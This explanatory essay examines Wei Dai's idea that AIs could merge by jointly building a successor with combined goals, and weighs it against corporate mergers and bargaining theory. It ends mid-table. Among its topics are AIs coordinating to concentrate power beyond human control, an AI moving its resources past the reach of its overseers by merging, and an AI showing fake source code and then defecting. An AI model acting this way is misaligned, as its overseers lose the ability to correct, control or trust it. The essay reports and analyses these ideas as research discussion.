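# Merging AIs by Combining Their Goals and Checking Each Other's Code: Where the Comparison with Corporate Mergers Breaks

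## Mergers, trade and the costs of each

A merger of AIs is a hypothetical arrangement in which two AI systems with different goals build one new system that pursues a mixture of both, and give it everything they own. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, proposed the idea in July 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. He reached it by thinking about companies. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) wrote that two corporations that want to cooperate for mutual gain can either trade or merge, and that the choice is a trade-off between different kinds of overhead.

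When corporations trade, they pay to bargain and to enforce their contracts. They also lose some deals because one side knows things the other does not. A seller whose machines are sound may be unable to prove it, so the buyer offers only what doubtful machines are worth, and a sale that would have suited both never happens. Merging avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, the losses that arise because the people who act for an organisation have interests of their own. Dai suggested that two AIs could avoid the main drawback of merging by building a new AI that pursues the agreed goal, because nobody inside it would have private interests. He thought that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a single agent.

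Ronald Coase described this trade-off in 1937. As Jensen and Meckling (1976) recount in *Theory of the Firm*, he argued that a firm will take an activity in-house whenever using the market costs more than using direct authority. Dai added that, for one kind of mind, the cost of direct authority might fall almost to nothing. How well the comparison holds depends on what a merger of companies combines and what it leaves separate.

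### What a corporate merger combines

Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, each corporation's board approves a merger agreement that sets the terms, any changes to the surviving corporation's charter, and how old shares convert into new shares, cash or other property. Ordinarily, the stockholders of each corporation then vote, and the merger needs a majority of the voting stock. When it takes effect, the merging corporations cease to exist separately, except for the survivor if one absorbs the others. The survivor receives their property and whatever they are owed, and their creditors can pursue it as if it had incurred their debts itself.

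A corporate merger agreement may set a penalty for a party that fails to complete the merger, and the other party can enforce it in court. In many mergers, a stockholder who did not vote for the deal can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to determine the fair value of their shares.

So a merger combines the firms' assets, debts and ownership, but not the aims of the people involved. None of these provisions concerns what managers and staff want, and it is hard to see how a legal provision could change what they want. A head of research who wanted a bigger budget before the merger still wants one afterwards, and now she is competing for the money with her counterpart from the other firm.

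Jensen and Meckling would object to the phrase "two corporations that want to cooperate". On their account, a firm is a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts among individuals, and its "behaviour", like a market's, is the outcome of many people's conflicting objectives. They note that few people think of the wheat market as a person with intentions, but people often make this mistake about organisations. If they are right, a corporate merger rearranges contracts among people who keep their goals, whereas Dai's proposal would replace the goals of the AIs being merged.

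### Agency cost

Jensen and Meckling also gave agency cost its standard definition, the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. It arises when a principal engages an agent to act on the principal's behalf and leaves some decisions to the agent, as when shareholders hire a manager. The shareholders spend money on watching and restraining the manager through audits, budget limits and pay schemes (monitoring). The manager may spend resources on guarantees that he will not harm them (bonding). Even when both have spent as much on this as is worthwhile, some of the manager's decisions will differ from those that would have served the shareholders best. The residual loss is what that difference costs the shareholders, measured in money.

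Agency costs arise at every level of the organisation, because the manager depends on divisional vice-presidents whom he cannot fully control. They arise even where nobody is clearly the boss; Jensen and Meckling give the example of writing their own paper together. Dai calls these costs "perpetual" because they last as long as the organisation does.

Different ways of organising an activity produce more or less of this cost. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), Jensen's later work repeatedly draws on the same idea that people's differing interests create costly conflicts, and that each kind of activity tends to end up in the organisational form that handles its conflicts at the lowest cost. In a 2019 post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai drew a conclusion about company size from much the same premise. He argued that the costs of coordinating humans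 grow faster than the number of humans, so companies grow to a certain size and then stop. A company whose workers were all AIs loyal to its chief executive would avoid nearly all the costs that come from differences in values, and could grow much bigger.

Trade has agency costs too, because companies negotiate through purchasing managers and sales staff. *The Visible Hand, The Invisible Hand and Efficiency* (Goldman and Gorton, 2000) models a market like this, in which agents negotiate prices for their principals and need contracts that motivate them to do it well. This is consistent with Dai's claim, which is only that merging *increases* agency costs. But an AI with no staff would save on agency costs when it trades as well as when it merges. The case for merging then depends on the difference between the two savings, and on the costs of trade that remain when each AI does its own negotiating.

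### Goals as numbers

Dai's proposal requires goals in a form that two parties can add together. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act with the highest such average.

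Suppose one AI cares about forests, another cares about astronomy, and they must decide what to do with a mountain. A weighted sum of their goals multiplies the number each AI assigns to an option by a weight and adds the results.

| Plan | Forest AI | Astronomy AI | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees everywhere | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Telescopes everywhere | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
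| Telescopes on the summit, trees on the slopes | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

A joint AI with equal weights shares the mountain. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it plants trees everywhere, and the astronomy AI gets nothing. (Probability enters in the same way for a single agent. If a full planting had only a 60% chance of taking root and were otherwise worthless, its expected utility to the forest AI would be 0.6 × 10 = 6, and that AI too would rather share the mountain for a certain 7.)

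The weights mean nothing until someone fixes the scale of each utility function. Doubling all of the astronomy AI's numbers doesn't change its own choices, because 20 beats 12 just as 10 beat 6. But the equal-weight sum now gives 10 to telescopes everywhere and 9.5 to the shared mountain, so the joint AI covers the mountain in telescopes. Equal weights are therefore not a neutral arrangement that two AIs could adopt without an argument.

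### Bargaining, enforcement, defection and hold-up

The two AIs could draw the tree line at many different heights and both be better off than if they fought over the mountain, but they rank those heights in opposite orders. This is a bargaining problem as Fearon (1998) defines it in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*: both parties prefer any of several workable agreements to no agreement, but they disagree about which is best. Fearon adds that such problems usually take time, as the parties make offers and counteroffers or hold out in the hope that the other will give way. Neither knows the least that the other would accept, so both can bluff.

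Enforcement is the problem of making sure that the parties keep an agreement. Defection is breaking the agreement for one's own gain. The standard model of why enforcement matters is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a common version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

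| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 does better by defecting in either case, and the same holds for player 2. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each have got by cooperating.

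Trade is a prisoner's dilemma when nothing enforces the parties' promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes Bill, who has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap but would prefer a blue one. Each would most like to have two caps. If they choose separately whether to hand over a cap, each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does, so the swap they both want does not happen. Promising beforehand does not change this by itself, because it leaves the payoffs as they were. A penalty for defecting can change it, and a contract enforced by a court provides one. If anyone who defects loses 3 points, defecting yields 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperating still yields 3 and 0, so both players cooperate.

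Without a court, parties who deal with each other repeatedly can enforce an agreement by threatening to retaliate if it is broken. Fearon gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could attack the other's. The threat works only if both sides care enough about the future. But in Fearon's model, a longer future also raises the stakes of the original terms, which gives the parties a reason to bargain harder and delay agreement, so making agreements easier to enforce can make them harder to reach. If this carries over to AIs, a merger would be an extreme case, since its terms are supposed to be permanent.

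Hold-up is a different problem from defection. Suppose a supplier builds a plant next to a customer's factory to make a part that nobody else buys. Once the plant is built, the customer can demand a lower price because the supplier has no other buyer. The customer can do this without breaking the contract if the contract left the price open or is up for renewal. A supplier that expects this may never build the plant, which leaves both companies worse off.

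### What an AI merger would have to achieve

In Dai's definition of a merger, two AIs create a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, and they transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each original AI only has to verify, during the initial construction, that the new AI will try to optimise the agreed utility function.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates part of the attraction of merging. If one joint AI makes both players' moves and weights their payoffs equally, mutual cooperation scores 3, one-sided defection 2.5 and mutual defection 1. The joint AI cooperates on both sides, and no separate player is left who could gain by defecting. But if player 1's weight is above 0.6, the joint AI has player 1 defect alone. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, this scores 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and leaves player 2 with 0. Player 2 could have had 1 without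 any agreement, so it would refuse to merge on those terms. A merger can therefore take care of enforcement in this game, but only after the players have agreed on weights.

The proposal also assumes that each party can tell what the new AI will do. Dai wrote that checking a machine while it is being built "seems much easier" than establishing what code an existing AI runs, but gave no proof. The rest of the proposal depends on whether one program can verify another, first as a matter of logic and then with real software and hardware.

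Within two months, Dai came to doubt that a combined goal would be acceptable to both parties. In September 2008, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, he described pairs of AIs that would refuse to merge into a maximiser of a weighted sum of their utility functions, but might agree to merge into something that is irrational under standard decision theory. In 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he still thought it likely that AIs will coordinate much more easily than humans do, for example by combining their utility functions.

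If each AI's code passes the other's check and both like the combined goal, bargaining, hold-up and defection might disappear. Or they might only happen earlier, when the two AIs are still separate, have not agreed how to weight their goals, and one has already begun spending resources on the merger.

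## The case that AIs can merge as corporations cannot

Dai's 2008 message was vague about how a merger would work. The following year cousin_it, a sceptic on the forum LessWrong, asked for details, and Dai described the whole procedure. One AI proposes a decision algorithm for the joint AI, meaning its goal and how it makes choices. The other makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree. They then build the joint AI together, each monitoring the construction to make sure that the joint AI implements the agreed algorithm. Finally, each transfers all its resources to the joint AI and shuts down.

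The mutual watching comes from Tim Freeman, another contributor to the SL4 list, who had proposed a way for one AI to prove to another what code it runs. In Freeman's scheme, AI A agrees to be replaced by a new machine, A′, and both A and B watch it being built. A then gives A′ everything it owns and shuts down. B knows what code A′ runs because it saw the code go in. Dai noticed that the scheme becomes a merger if B also gives its resources to A′ and shuts down. He knew of no standard name for the technology, so he called it "secure joint construction".

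Dai also gave a version that starts with two people instead of AIs. They program a robot together, physically hand it everything they own, and then die. The robot carries out whatever plan they agreed on, and neither person can back out.

Dai first described the procedure in terms of proposals and joint construction, but cousin_it wanted a model simple enough to write in Python. Dai replied with a game based on the prisoner's dilemma. Each player sends a string of text to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct string and uses the string as that machine's program. Each player can then transfer its resources to its machine, which will make that player's moves, or keep them and play for itself.

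Suppose both players send the same program, which cooperates if both have sent it and transferred their resources, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3. If one player sends a different program or keeps its resources, the other player's program defects, and the player that deviated gets at most 1. Neither gains by deviating, so the arrangement is stable.

The model assumes a service that builds exactly what the players ask for. When a commenter objected that rebuilding oneself under supervision might take a lot of resources, or be infeasible for AIs far apart in space, Dai agreed and said that the necessary technology was "being assumed into existence".

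### Why check a new machine

The two AIs have a reason to build something rather than just show each other their code, because the code they show may not be the code they are running. *Proof of Collusion*, a post about AIs that can prove things about themselves, includes an example from a commenter named Nisan. An AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if its partner does. It shows the partner this program as its own source code, waits for the partner to cooperate, and then defects. Everything the partner could prove about the program was true, but a different program was making the AI's decisions.

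*How could AIs see each other's source code?* separates the problem of proving what code a running system runs now from that of proving what it will run in future. Max H, who answered the post, treated the present code as an empirical fact that an AI would have to infer from observation. An inspector might, for instance, attach a debugger to the processor and copy the contents of memory. The inspector would then have to work out from a mass of machine code what the system is trying to do, while the system's owner might have good reason to mislead it.

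When a machine is under construction, both inspectors can read its code first and then watch it being installed. The new AI has no history to reconstruct and no private goals yet, and the parties can choose a design that is easy to check, which an existing AI may not have. Dai called this "much easier", but checking an existing AI is very hard, and the parties still have to trust the new machine's hardware and understand its code.

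The parties must still ask whether the program will ever rewrite itself to pursue something else, but they can do so before they switch the machine on. If they can establish that it won't, they need no supervisor afterwards and avoid the agency costs that a merged company bears for as long as it exists.

The saving could be large. Suppose a company loses $5 million a year to supervision and to decisions that its managers make for their own benefit. At an interest rate of 5%, losing that amount every year forever is equivalent to losing $100 million today. Two AIs facing the same losses should be willing to pay up to $100 million to inspect the joint AI, provided they never have to repeat the inspection.

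### Merging and readable source code

In 2009, people discussing how AIs might cooperate mostly started from a different assumption, suggested by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. They assumed that the AIs had common knowledge of each other's source code, meaning that each knows the other's code, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Dai conjectured that any cooperation possible under this assumption is also possible with secure joint construction, and vice versa.

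He argued informally that if AIs can all read each other's code, they will probably all rewrite themselves to use the same decision algorithm. Machines running one algorithm can count as a single machine spread over several places. He preferred to picture a single central machine because this avoids some engineering questions, such as how the scattered parts recognise one another. He thought the AIs would solve those problems themselves if they found it better to stay spread out.

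cousin_it and another commenter, Benja, then formalized the conjecture. They took an arbitrary two-player game and built two larger games from it.

In the merger game, each player names a plan for both players and a fallback move for itself. The players carry out the plan if they both named the same one, and otherwise each makes its fallback move. In the source-code game, each player submits a program that takes the other's program as input, always finishes running, and outputs a move.

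Any stable agreement in the merger game has a counterpart in the source-code game. Both players submit the same program, which compares the other program with itself. If the two match, it plays its part of the plan; otherwise, it plays the fallback.

Benja believed that the converse also held but could not prove it. The missing step came from cousin_it and uses the security level, which is the most that a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. No player in the source-code game will settle for less than its security level, since it could submit a program that guarantees that much. So in the merger game, each player only needs a fallback that holds the other player to that player's security level, so that neither can gain by breaking away. Both games can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least its security level.

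In the prisoner's dilemma, the security level is 1, which a player can guarantee by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so both technologies can enforce it. Neither can enforce a deal in which player 1 always defects and player 2 always cooperates, because player 2 would get 0, which is below the security level.

Benja then found that players in the source-code game can share a lottery, which the merger game as first defined did not allow. Suppose each player submits the common program together with a randomly picked number, 0 or 1, and the programs add the two numbers. If the sum is odd, only player 1 defects, and if it is even, only player 2 defects. Each player gets 5 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2.5. Neither can change the odds, because the other's number is random.

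The fix was to let players in the merger game name a lottery over plans, and cousin_it then proved that the two games sustain the same outcomes. Dai saw no reason why a joint machine could not run a lottery. He also saw a practical advantage in merging, which is that a joint AI can draw the lot itself. Separate AIs using Benja's trick seem to need to hand over their programs simultaneously, since a player that saw the other's number first could choose its own number to win. They would need some cryptographic method to prevent this.

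This is decent support for the conjecture, at least for two players and programs that always finish. But the proof only covers which agreements the players could keep. There may be a great many of these, and the proof doesn't determine which one they would reach.

### Doing without a court

Dai saw both technologies as substitutes for a court. They would let AIs enforce agreements without a trusted third party, perhaps more reliably than courts enforce contracts. In 2008, he had suggested that a group of minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could adopt a common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. He worried that the process would stall when only two groups were left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party. If two parties can supervise a construction themselves, the last two groups don't need a third party and can merge as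 well.

Dai gave his best example of why enforcement matters in a 2019 discussion about war. A commenter had argued that war happens only when the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win, since otherwise they would agree to avoid the fighting and its losses. Dai replied that this assumes they can enforce such an agreement.

Suppose countries A and B both know that A would win a war and conquer B with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B on nine of the ten faces. Each country would have the same chances as in the war and save $1 trillion. But if nothing enforces the result, A can lose the roll and invade anyway. B's probability of being taken over then rises to 0.99, which is 0.9 from the die plus 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 from the war A starts if it loses the roll.

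| | Chance that A takes over B | Average war cost to each side |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.90 | $1 trillion |
| Die roll, enforced | 0.90 | $0 |
| Die roll, not enforced | 0.99 | $0.1 trillion |

If war was worth fighting for A before the roll, it would still be worth fighting after A lost the roll, because A's chance of winning the war and the cost of fighting it would be the same. B can foresee this. If B values its independence at more than $10 trillion, a one-in-ten chance of keeping it is worth the $1 trillion that a war would cost, and B does better by fighting at once than by accepting the unenforced roll. In that case, B will refuse to roll the die, and the two countries will fight a war that both could have avoided.

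Dai considered a variation in which B gives in without a roll and A compensates B for the one-in-ten chance it has given up. This fails for the same reason, because once A controls B, A can seize everything B owns, including the compensation.

Two AIs in this position could leave the die roll to a joint AI. By the time it rolled, it would hold both sides' weapons, and no separate A would exist to reject the result.

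A and B can still disagree about whether A should get nine faces, though. Suppose A values taking over B at $10 trillion. The war is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = $8 trillion to A, so A gains from any enforced roll that gives it more than an 80% chance. If B values its independence at $20 trillion, the war is worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = $1 trillion to B, and B gains from any roll that gives A less than a 95% chance. Both sides therefore prefer any figure between 80% and 95% to war. A wants 94% and B wants 81%, and a joint AI that will faithfully carry out either one doesn't help them choose.

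Dai had accepted this limit ten years earlier. When a critic said he could not see how merging helped with bargaining, Dai agreed that it didn't. "I'm trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining," he wrote. The critic replied that an agreement is the solution to a bargaining problem, and asked how Dai could assume an agreement without solving that problem. Dai answered that he was treating bargaining as a separate problem and assuming that AIs have some way to solve it. He said a method that also removed bargaining would be better, but might be too ambitious.

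How much the limit matters depends on which problem does more damage, and Dai thought enforcement usually does. In 2019 he pointed to large companies, which suffer from shirking, infighting, empire building and red tape. Everyone in them might gladly agree to stop, but nobody could enforce the agreement. He also argued that academics chase publications because a university can enforce a promise to reward published papers much more easily than a promise to reward work on the most important problems. These are plausible interpretations rather than measurements, and the war example shows that both problems can occur in the same dispute.

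### What humans cannot do

In 2019 Dai described two equivalent ways for AIs to coordinate. They could modify their own utility functions into a compromise, in a way each could verify, or build a successor with the compromise utility function and hand control to it. Dai wrote that this "simply isn't something that humans can do."

A commenter suggested that people do something like merging when they have children, who adopt a mix of their parents' values and eventually inherit their property. Dai replied that parents usually hand over their resources as late as they can, whereas AIs would do so as soon as possible, so coordination is probably not the main reason people have children. That seems right about motive, but the stronger contrast is that parents cannot read a child's values, let alone set them in agreed proportions before the child is born.

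Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attribute the contrast to skill. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that AIs might build a single successor to represent their combined goals, or inspect each other's minds for honesty. If inspection proves hard, two AIs might redesign themselves so that each can see the other is trustworthy, or oversee the construction of a third AI that both trust. An AI could invite humans to join such a project, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could neither propose a trustworthy design of their own nor tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

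In this version of the case, humans are excluded because they are bad at inspecting designs, which is a different obstacle from having private interests. AIs must therefore be able to understand each other's designs too. A weak AI might have to merge with one whose designs it cannot follow, and it would then be in much the same position as the humans.

Dai's wording assumed AIs with utility functions, and several readers doubted that real AIs would have ones that could be separated out and added together. Dai replied in 2019 that AIs might only need to isolate the parts of their neural networks that encode what they want, then build a system that optimises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If some AIs could not separate their goals from the rest of their thinking, he expected that others, nearly as intelligent, could, and that those AIs would be able to merge and would outcompete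 the rest.

Dai also had a broader argument that does not depend on merging. He argued that designers, or evolution among AIs, will eventually be able to explore far more kinds of mind than biological evolution could. Some of those minds will be much better at coordinating than humans are, and designers and evolution will select for this because coordination is a competitive advantage. Another commenter objected that natural selection often favours organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with a mechanism to ensure it is mutual. This meets the objection, but the argument then depends on the mechanism, and the one he had described in detail is secure joint construction.

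By 2023 it seemed more likely that AIs would lack explicit utility functions, and Dai extended the argument. He thought AIs that repeatedly improve themselves would probably end up with a utility function or some other stable, explicit statement of their values, because it would protect them from manipulation and gradual changes in what they want, and make coordination easier. Even without one, he thought, AIs could negotiate and jointly build successors whose values were a compromise. The nearest human analogy he could find was raising children together, and he expected building successors to take AIs much less effort and be more effective.

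In the second route, the parties still build a machine together, but its goal is no longer a weighted sum of theirs. Without numbers to weight, they have to describe the compromise in some other way and then check that the finished machine follows it, so both the bargaining and the checking become less exact. Dai noted that either route favours AIs with simple values, such as one whose only goal is to make paperclips, and he considered this bad news for AI risk.

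### One agent, shared law and correctable AIs

Dai expected mergers to continue if merging takes few resources and the gains from cooperation are large. A joint AI can merge with a third party, and the result with a fourth, until one agent is left that pursues a weighted average of all the original goals. This can happen without conquest, as long as each AI prefers its share of the combined goal to what it could get alone. Yudkowsky and Soares are less sure, and call it a hard question whether one AI or several would dominate. They also describe another route to a single AI, in which one system gets far enough ahead to control the rest.

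The economist Robin Hanson compared a future of highly capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need a country that respects their property. Hanson argued that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they apply to humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings, and so people should try to help today's legal institutions survive. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs which can merge their goals do not need law to keep the peace with one another, let alone the same law that protects humans, so working to preserve legal institutions for this purpose would probably be futile.

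In an interview with Filan (2026), *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi defends a version of Hanson's view. Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues that AIs with property rights would be reluctant to rob humans because doing so would make all property less secure. He imagines three grades of AI, A, B and C, with the A's the least capable. If the AIs took everything from humans because humans were no longer useful, the A's would see that the same might happen to them once they became obsolete.

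If merging were possible, the A's could ask for a share in a joint AI's goal while they still had something to offer. That would protect them after they became obsolete, whatever happened to human property. Assadi's argument depends on AIs remaining separate owners and relying on a general rule against theft. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans would be safe even then. They point out that neighbours don't see a person who takes eggs from a hen as a thief, and that AIs could likewise respect each other's property and ignore ours. If they are right, humans lose the protection of law with or without mergers, and Dai's argument is only one of several for that conclusion.

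Dai's other consequence concerns corrigible AIs, meaning AIs that let humans shut them down or change how they work. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* claims that such an AI could seemingly not merge with one that is not corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way. Suppose a company can shut down AI A, and nobody can shut down AI B. If the company can also shut down the joint AI, B has a reason to refuse the merger, because A's overseers could then shut down the AI that holds all of B's resources. If the company cannot, A has a reason to refuse, because merging would move its resources beyond the reach of the people who were supposed to control it.

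An AI that cannot merge would compete alone against AIs that can. Dai concluded that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs, which was one reason he gave for being pessimistic about particular methods. How much an AI is handicapped depends on how many of its rivals are free of human control, since AIs that answer to the same overseers in the same way could presumably still merge.

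Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes the danger that AIs' high ability to coordinate will concentrate resources and power, and the difficulty of winning a race while observing safety constraints. In the comments, one reader wrote that if two advanced AIs actually met, they could easily examine each other's networks and learn everything about each other's utility functions and prior commitments. The reader gave no argument for this, and it goes well beyond Dai's own claim about machines under construction.

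## The case that the difference is one of degree

When Dai argued in 2019 that AIs will coordinate easily, Robin Hanson replied that the claim seemed implausible on its face, though he was open to argument. Hanson had also written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". If he is right, giving two AIs a single goal removes one obstacle to cooperation but leaves others. AIs might then coordinate better than companies do, perhaps much better, but differ from them only in degree.

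### Shared goals and scattered knowledge

Suppose two ambulance crews want the same thing, an ambulance in each of two villages. Covering both villages is worth 10 to each crew, and covering only one is worth 5. If the crews can't talk and each picks a village at random, they go to the same one half the time and get 7.5 on average. Even though their goals are identical, they need a dispatcher or a rule agreed beforehand to make sure they cover both villages.

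A joint AI would be its own dispatcher as long as its parts could communicate with each other. Parts that were out of contact would face the same problem as the crews and need the same kind of rule that humans use.

Dai found the remark puzzling, because most real-world coordination costs seemed to him to come from differences in values, and he asked Hanson what the other factors were. A commenter who agreed with Hanson suggested three: common knowledge that values match, common knowledge that everyone is willing to cooperate, and an understanding of what cooperation would gain. But two AIs that watched each other build a joint AI would plausibly have all three, so this list does little to weaken Dai's case.

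Knowledge scattered among many people is a harder problem. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* gives the example of doily-makers, who know that customers exist but still have to find them. Even if everyone had the same values, a doily-maker would not know who wants a doily. The post's explanation is that humans evolved to coordinate in small groups that meet face to face, and large-scale problems became common only with cheap long-distance communication.

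Another commenter, in a separate exchange with Dai, made a similar point about prices. Finding out what an action costs in someone else's field takes detailed work, and a price condenses the answer into one number. This helps even when everyone is honest and wants the same thing. A joint AI might therefore use something like prices among its own parts.

There is some experimental evidence that merging causes trouble of this kind. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) let subjects in laboratory "firms" develop their own culture and then merged the firms in pairs. Performance fell after the merger. The subjects had expected the merged firm to do better than it did, and they blamed members of the other firm rather than the clash of cultures. People in real companies may make the same mistake and blame selfishness or incompetence for problems caused by a clash of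 habits. That would lead an observer to overestimate how much a shared goal could fix.

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* extends Dai's position. It argues that markets, contracts and prices exist because humans cannot share the contents of their minds. An AI that had learned contract law could pass on the relevant parts of its neural network like a file, so AIs would have little reason to stay separate enough to trade.

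Several commenters doubted that copies of an AI could easily share skills. If AIs learn on the job by changing their own networks, two copies may soon be too different to exchange what they have learned. One commenter compared the idea to copying functions from somebody else's software, which is useful, but integrating them takes a lot of work and the code may be unsafe. Another said that an AI working inside a company will know things the company wants kept from other copies. The post's author answered that most of what a job requires is general skill, which the AI would already have, and that the rest can usually be summarised.

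That answer is plausible for two copies of one system but weaker for two AIs with different designs and goals, which are the ones that would need to merge. Dai's procedure has them hand over all their information, but it specifies little about what the joint AI would have to do to use it.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai imagined a company of loyal AIs that would need no explicit utility functions. It would face a similar burden. A commenter noted that communicating a full plan might still take a lot of resources even if every worker were perfectly loyal. So merging may nearly eliminate agency costs but leave a communication burden that grows with the organisation, as it does in a company.

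### How fast the ability grows

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate with each other much better than humans can. But he argues that the ability to coordinate is continuous and will probably improve in small steps, at different rates for different AIs. He expects humans to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than humans. A flawless coalition of AIs would then become a problem only after humans were no longer in charge.

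Barnett also thinks law and trade will stay useful. They arise fairly reliably among agents with separate values and unequal power, because even powerful agents usually lose less by working within a system of law than by going to war. A group that coordinates unusually well would not necessarily destroy that system.

The reply to Barnett was that an ability can grow continuously and still end with many AIs acting as one agent. He answered that in that case people would see power concentrating gradually, notice the harm before it became extreme, and be able to pull back.

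But a steady improvement in ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose two AIs would each gain 20 from an honest merger and lose 100 if the joint AI turned out to favour the other. If their checks make it 80% likely that the merger is honest, merging is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4 to each, and they stay apart. At 85% it is worth 17 − 15 = 2, and they merge. The threshold is about 83%, and improvements below it don't change what the AIs do. Pooling a tenth of their resources first would not lower the threshold, because it shrinks the possible gain and loss by the same proportion, although it might teach them how good their checks are. Barnett's prediction is more plausible if different pairs of AIs face different stakes, because they would then cross their thresholds at different times.

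Even a modest advantage in coordination may be dangerous. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post pointed out that European powers fought each other constantly and still divided up much of the world. They did this without merging. A Native American who expected to be safe under the rules that kept the peace between those powers would have been disastrously wrong. The commenter added that groups which outcoordinate their neighbours often fail to reach peace among themselves, perhaps because a larger group has harder problems to solve. This supports the view that coordination comes in degrees, but it removes most of the comfort Barnett draws from that view.

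### Inseparable goals and runaway copies

Some readers had doubted that an AI could separate its goals from the rest of its neural network. Dai replied that AIs able to do so would outcompete the others, but he conceded that the parties would probably have to look inside each other's networks to agree on how much weight each one's goals should get.

The competition argument depends on the size of two effects. An AI that becomes 5% less productive by keeping its goals separable comes out ahead if merging saves it 8% of its output, but falls behind if merging saves only 3%. The first AI of this kind also has nobody to merge with, so it must survive for a while without those savings. Dai allowed for a similar tradeoff in his answer to Hanson, writing that designers or evolution might have to give up some ability to coordinate in exchange for something else they value, though he did not expect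 this without a specific reason. One sceptic thought the burden of proof lay on Dai's side, because nobody had modelled how AIs and coalitions with different goals and unequal computing power would negotiate or fight.

The commenter who raised the point about neural networks also argued that coordination might be harder for AIs than for humans. Having a body makes it difficult for a human to hide from a government or act anonymously. A program that can copy itself anywhere in the world may much more easily break an agreement and escape punishment. AIs might also have less common ground because their goals and ways of thinking vary more.

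Dai answered with his broader argument that competition will favour minds that coordinate well. That argument is about the long run and doesn't explain how a partner would detect a hidden copy that outlived the merger, so the objection stands until someone does.

Other commenters disagreed about whether openness would favour AIs. One noted that an AI can show its source code and an exact record of its memory, while humans have only stories and unreliable recollection. Another answered that an AI may choose which code to show to get the effect it wants, and that an AI that always shows its real code may be easy to exploit. Humans handle the same problem by forming small circles of trust within a less trustworthy world. AIs might do the same, perhaps in larger circles, but how much larger depends partly on how well one AI can check another in practice.

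### An efficient bargain by another name

One commenter argued that Dai's compromise utility function was "precisely equivalent to Coasean efficiency". An outcome is efficient when no available change would help one party without hurting another. The name comes from Coase's idea that people who can bargain at no cost will reach such an outcome. If the parties can also use lotteries, every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Two traders who strike an efficient deal therefore reach the outcome that a joint AI with suitable weights would have chosen.

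For example, sharing the mountain gives the forest AI 7 and the astronomy AI 6, and a joint AI with equal weights would choose it. The two AIs could also agree to share as separate owners. If negotiating and policing the deal takes 1 point from each, they finish with 6 and 5. The commenter would call this outcome constrained-efficient, meaning the best available given those unavoidable losses. Humans face such losses too, and so would any other agents.

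On this view, merging is worthwhile if each party loses less from building and inspecting the joint AI than the 1 point it saves by merging. Coase described the same calculation for firms, which supports the claim that AIs and companies differ in degree.

The equivalence is incomplete because traders never have to state the weights their deal implies. Two people can swap caps without deciding whose happiness counts for more. AIs that merge must agree on explicit weights before they build anything, and those weights will also apply to situations neither has thought of yet. So merging may make a bargain easier to enforce but harder to reach in the first place.

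Dai doubted the comparison between building a successor and raising a child, because coordination is probably not the main reason people have children. Another reader pointed out that noble families often arranged marriages to avoid damaging conflicts. This is a better parallel, because coordination was the purpose and an heir could inherit both families' holdings. But neither family could inspect the heir before the wedding or decide how much he would care about his mother's relatives. They also had to wait for him to grow up, and they remained separate in the meantime.

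### A corporate merger step by step

Companies that merge already go through something very like Dai's procedure.

| What the parties must do | Two companies | Two AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what they are getting | Due diligence | Inspection of the joint AI's code |
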